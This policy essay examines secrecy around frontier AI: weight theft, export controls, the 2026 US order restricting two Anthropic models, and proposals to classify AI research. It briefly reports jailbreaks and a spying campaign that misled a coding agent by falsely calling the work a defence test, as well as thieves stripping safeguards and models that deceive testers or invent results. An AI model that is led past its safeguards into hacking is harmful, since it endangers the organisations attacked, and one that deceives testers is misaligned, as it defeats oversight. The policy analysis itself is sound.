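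If a developer improves its model every few months, a stolen copy will soon be behind, much as the Soviet copy of the first plutonium bomb was soon out of date. But the thief could still remove the safeguards, distil the model without anyone monitoring the requests, and use it to speed up research on a successor. This last use would matter more as AI does more of AI research, because the thief would gain part of the developer's research capacity as well as its product.

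### Weights, insights, know-how and data

A laboratory has several kinds of secret, and they leak in different ways.

| Secret | Copying it | Rediscovering it | Using it to counter the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact, within hours | A rival can train an equivalent in months, with enough chips | Helps a lot, because an attacker can test tricks in private |
| Algorithmic insights | One conversation may be enough | Likely within months if rivals know it works | Helps little |
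| Training know-how | Slow, mainly by hiring people | Possible through many costly experiments | Helps little |
| Data | Easy to copy as files, and partly through distillation | Easy for public text, hard for private records | May show an attacker where to plant misleading material |

The months in the table are judgments based on the lags above. No one has measured how long an algorithmic insight stays secret. The history of reasoning models suggests that an important insight stays secret for about four months after its owner starts selling a product that uses it.

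Model weights are very expensive to produce and very cheap to copy. In the earlier illustration of lead time, secrecy helped most when the building time was short, and a copied file needs practically none. A competitor without the weights could train its own equivalent, but it would need thousands of chips and several months, so good security can protect a real lead. Security also makes a model harder to counter. If a bank uses a model to spot intruders, a hacker with the weights can keep changing an attack at home until the model misses it.

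An insight is the hardest to protect, because hundreds of employees may need it for their work and any of them could remember it after leaving. Training know-how is more practical, like a shipyard's, and includes knowing how to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and which warning signs mean that a run is failing. Chinese companies already have a good deal of it. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the later stages that teach a finished base model particular skills. Z.ai made these improvements in about two months. An export rule on training methods would come too late to withhold what its engineers already know, though it might still slow their next steps.

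### What a few months could be used for

The case for keeping a lead depends on what people do with the time. AISI calls the lag between closed and downloadable models a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before anyone can download a similarly capable one. In June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put the lag at perhaps five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). A company with a lead can also use some of it to test a model for dangerous behaviour without falling behind its competitors.

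Releasing the weights permanently ends this period. The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone can train away its refusals. Epoch found that by October 2026, GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Henry Papadatos, of the French non-profit SaferAI, concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, disagrees. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke into them in July 2026, and he thinks the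 systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Hugging Face earns its money by distributing open models, but its example still shows that a defender could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers during an emergency without permission from a company or a foreign government.

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, worry about that permission because they think access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence. Allies that depend on American models are therefore exposed if Washington cuts them off, and the two recommend open models as one form of insurance. They also note that basic failings, such as unpatched systems, still cause most break-ins. An organisation that takes two years to update its computers would gain little from six months' notice.

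These disputes are mostly about releasing weights, which some safety research requires, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. Keeping research methods secret raises a separate problem, because outsiders cannot check work they don't know about. If a company discovers a training method that makes models better at deceiving their testers, its competitors may adopt something similar before any independent researcher has studied it. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems so they can assess the models' capabilities and safety measures. He also warned against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight.

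Kaplan's proposal would share the secret with a few trusted outsiders, as in Swire's information-sharing case. CAISI has already tested Mythos Preview and other closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, using a cloud service that let the companies keep the weights. Evaluators who examine training methods would have to learn more. A competitor or a spy could then recruit any of them, although a large laboratory already trusts hundreds of its own employees with the same knowledge.

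## Government restrictions on AI models in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the US government added AI model weights to its export controls. In June 2026 it began requiring a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models, even over the internet. Officials never enforced the control on weights, and they lifted the June restriction after eighteen days. They have since relied more on informal arrangements with developers. Some researchers want Congress to let the government classify AI research.

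### The export control on model weights

On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to any other country. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), the Bureau had seen Chinese companies buy controlled chips through subsidiaries outside China. It expected weights to be even easier to divert, because a copy can reach any country immediately.

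Officials would normally have approved exports to 18 allies and refused them elsewhere. A Japanese company could therefore expect to get a copy of a controlled model, while a Swiss one could not. A summary of the rule on Mondaq explains which models the entry covered:

| Clause | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The entry covered only models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning |
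| Published weights | Anyone could export weights that were already public |
| Weaker closed models | A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than that of the most powerful open-weight model |
| Closed models built on published weights | These were exempt if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10 per cent of the total if that was higher |

The Bureau believed that no existing model met these terms, but it expected some to do so soon.

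The exemptions apply a test of foreign availability, much like the Corson panel's question about other sources. Suppose the most powerful open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A company could then export a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence, although that is twice the threshold. If a foreign company later published a model that took 5 × 10²⁶, the limit would automatically rise to match it, which the old limits on encryption keys did not do.

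However, the Bureau compared models by the number of operations used to train them, which it called a reasonable proxy for performance. The proxy can be badly wrong. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained a model nearly as good as GPT-5 with about an eleventh as many operations. GPT-5 fell below the threshold, so the entry would not have covered it. If training GPT-5 had taken twice as many operations, the entry would have restricted it even after anyone could download a model almost as good.

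Because published weights were exempt, a company could have posted its best model online for everyone, including the Chinese army, without the licence it would have needed to sell a copy to a bank in Zurich. The rules on fundamental research create a similar incentive to publish.

Entry 4E091 could mainly have stopped a rival from acquiring a model's weights through a sale or a transfer between subsidiaries, which would also have made the model harder to counter. A licence requirement does not stop thieves, but the rule might have discouraged theft indirectly by letting companies from the United States and the listed allies skip the licence for many exports if they met security standards for storing the weights. The rule did not restrict customers who used a model on its developer's computers, so a rival could still have copied some of the model's abilities through distillation.

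The control was never enforced, so its effectiveness is untested. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Bureau announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Bureau formally removed the entry in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. According to Holland & Knight, the Bureau also dropped its claim to control foreign models trained on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn had thought this claim would cover nearly every advanced closed model in the world, but doubted that all foreign developers would hear about it or obey.

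### The order to Anthropic

By May 2026 Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic then released Fable 5, a version of Mythos that it had blocked from cybersecurity tasks.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

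Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive had told officials about it. The officials feared that attackers could use the jailbreak to get the model's help with hacking.

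Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to both the evidence and the procedure. Anthropic said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

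Anthropic also said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present. It had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the people who used them, partly by keeping customers' data for 30 days. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had helped it test the safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company argued that if any narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release a model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in statute and based on technical facts.

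This is a serious objection, though it comes from the company that was losing sales. A narrow demonstration does not show how much more a skilled attacker could get from the same trick. But if GPT-5.5 could do everything in the demonstration, the order kept very little from a foreign attacker, who could have used OpenAI's model. Lutnick's letter contained no evidence that would let an outsider decide who was right.

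### The security case for acting

The government had good reason to worry about foreigners who use a model without possessing it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding flaws, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. The group got the agent to do this by falsely presenting the work as a test of the organisations' defences. It did not need to steal any weights or train its own model.

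Models were also improving quickly. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models had gone in eighteen months from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. Anthropic said that a preview of Mythos had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

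Woodward and Rogoyski also caution that the agent succeeded against only a few of its thirty targets and sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work. It exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which an organisation can fix without stopping anyone from using AI. The National Cyber Security Centre found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

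Restricting access can stop a rival from paying to use a model. It can also slow copying, because developers need Fable 5's answers to distil it. But a rule based on nationality depends on knowing who each customer is. Anthropic had already accused Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts, and spies would presumably hide their identities too. Switching the models off for everyone removed the need to identify customers, but it also took the models away from defenders. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

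On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government approved it for American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version for the general public, stayed restricted. This arrangement resembles Swire's information-sharing case because the organisations with the most to repair got the powerful model while the public, including any attackers, had to wait. The administration lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

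Eighteen days is too short to show much about the effect on rivals. The order probably mattered more to allies, since it confirmed Woodward and Rogoyski's worry about depending on Washington for cyber defence. An ally that responded by adopting a Chinese open-weight model would reduce the influence Washington was trying to use. American satellite makers had a similar experience.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

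A customer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 sends a question to a data centre and gets an answer back. If the data centre is in the United States, the weights never leave the country. Reddie points out that the customer gets access to a capability without possessing the technology. Export law developed to control machines, files and drawings that a foreign recipient keeps.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. One was the 2018 Act's section on emerging and foundational technologies, which allows interim controls. The other lets the Bureau tell a company by letter that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Bureau can send the letter without first publishing a rule, so it can act within hours.

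Mayer Brown raises several difficulties with applying these provisions to Fable 5:

- **The item.** The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something. Lutnick did not say what Fable 5 was necessary for. The 2025 entry had covered weights, and this was apparently the first time the department had claimed control over a model itself.
- **The transfer.** In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.
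- **The destination.** The military-intelligence provision names particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services but no precedent for a restriction this wide.

The government could respond that an AI model differs from the software in the earlier opinions. A spreadsheet run remotely returns the results of the customer's own calculations, while a customer who asks Mythos for a working attack may receive technical information they did not have. If that information is on a control list, sending it abroad might be an export even if providing remote access to the model is not. Under this narrower theory, officials would have to examine what information a model can provide, and a developer could comply by blocking certain answers instead of whole countries.

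The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has yet to pass, suggests that its sponsors think the Bureau lacks power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its authority. The administration lifted the order days later, so the court may never have to decide the case.

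The November rule on chips avoids part of this problem because sending a chip to a foreign data centre is plainly an export. The Bureau has no such shipment to license when a model runs on computers in Virginia.

Mayer Brown suggests a less abrupt method for models. The Bureau could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list for items it has not yet placed elsewhere, to publish the abilities that concern it. Every developer would then know in advance which models needed a licence, but foreign governments could also read the published list.

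### Unpublished tests and limited releases

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed a less restrictive executive order. It asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify, and the order rules out mandatory licensing, as Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains.

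The White House finished the detailed framework by early August but did not publish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that outsiders did not know what standards companies had to meet. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish a review's results or disclose that it took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

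The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret. Developers who saw them could train a model to pass without making it safer, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which kinds of attack most worry American officials. But the government could still publish who must take the test, what counts as failure and how to appeal. Keeping the rest of the framework secret mainly prevents other Americans from checking whether officials treat companies fairly.

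The framework also leaves allies uncertain. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its release, so a restriction on sharing, or even a request to delay it, could deprive developers of experienced testers. It would also leave British defenders less time to prepare. Withholding the model from AISI would do little to stop China from acquiring it unless AISI was likely to leak it.

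If open-weight models catch up in four to eight months, a 30-day review takes up between an eighth and a quarter of a company's lead over them. The loss is probably smaller in practice, because companies can do their own testing during the same month and rivals cannot distil a model before its release. The delay would hurt more if the competitor were another company that had skipped the review.

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the order to Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group vetted by the federal government. According to *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026), by the risk-intelligence company RANE, OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration and said that such a process should not "become the long-term default". RANE warned that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and help Chinese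 companies sell competing models abroad.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That seems plausible, since a company that refuses a review has to consider whether it might get a letter, as Anthropic did. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the courts would quickly block a compulsory system without a plausible basis in statute. An informal request is harder to challenge because the company has agreed to it. This helps officials act quickly, but no judge examines whether the restriction does more good than harm.

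Developers also restrict their models without a government request. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and blocked certain kinds of task in Fable 5, including cybersecurity. Blocking particular features is among the restrictions that have affected ordinary users least so far, because people such as novelists and accountants don't need a model to write browser attacks. It does affect people who repair software, because finding a flaw to fix is much the same task as finding one to exploit. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found its safeguards too broad.

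Such limits can stop a customer from paying for access to a dangerous ability, and they give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. But a competitor can still train its own model, and a thief who has the weights can remove the limits. Reddie adds that companies acting as gatekeepers have commercial interests. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some announcements about dangerous AI are partly advertising. A company that reserves its best model for selected customers may be protecting the public, creating demand, or both.

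### Proposals to classify AI research

None of these measures restricts the ideas behind a model. Mark and Scher considered whether the government could classify AI research under a system modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, so that certain findings would be "born secret", even if a private company or university produced them. They wanted to keep dangerous methods from criminals and reckless developers as well as from foreign governments.

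They cite an early success for secrecy of this kind. In 1940, before the government imposed secrecy on atomic research, Leo Szilard and other physicists agreed to withhold several papers. One reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite a good material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured the same property incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Germany might have made more progress if the paper had been published.

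The secret lasted because the Germans believed their own mistaken measurement and could not see a working American reactor that would have revealed the error. AI developers are in a better position because they can see from a competitor's product that a method works, as several did with OpenAI's reasoning models. Classification could prevent employees from publishing the details or taking them to a foreign company, but it could not hide the product from customers.

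American law would also make research harder to restrict than weights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and nobody uses them to explain an idea. They expect more protection for training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, as Daniel Bernstein did with his encryption program. Weights are also easier to keep secret than insights, so the government would have the most legal freedom where secrecy is most likely to work.

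Courts have seldom had to decide whether publishing a government secret would meet the test of direct, immediate and irreparable danger. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to persuade the Supreme Court to stop *The New York Times* from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War, so classification alone is not enough to block publication. In 1979, a federal judge did block *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, reasoning that such a weapon could destroy the right to free speech along with life. But after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, the government dropped the case, and no higher court ruled on it.

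A judge in 1979 already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher pointed out in September 2025 that AI had caused no comparable destruction. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed two months later makes the danger of AI less speculative, but the government would still have to connect it to a particular paper. The government would struggle to show that a better training method would cause direct and immediate harm, because a rival might need months and thousands of chips to use it.

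Congress would probably have to pass a new law in any case. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher are certain that AI qualifies. A new agency would then need to write rules. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final version, with 30 to 60 days for public comment in between. Together, these steps could take seven or eight months, about as long as the longest estimates of the American lead. Congress could exempt the agency from most of them, as Mark and Scher recommend.

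They think a licence for releasing models would survive in court more easily than a ban on publishing research, provided it had clear standards, prompt decisions, a right to go to court, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would have done poorly on the first two of these conditions, since he gave no reason for the restriction and imposed it "until further notice". The Ninth Circuit judges had criticised the old encryption licences for similar faults.

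Even a lawful classification system would do little to stop a rival from countering American models, because insights into training help an attacker much less than the weights do. It could delay other countries from copying American ideas, but only ideas they don't already have. An American classification law would not apply to Chinese laboratories, so it could prevent an American university from discussing a method that its students could read about in a Chinese paper.
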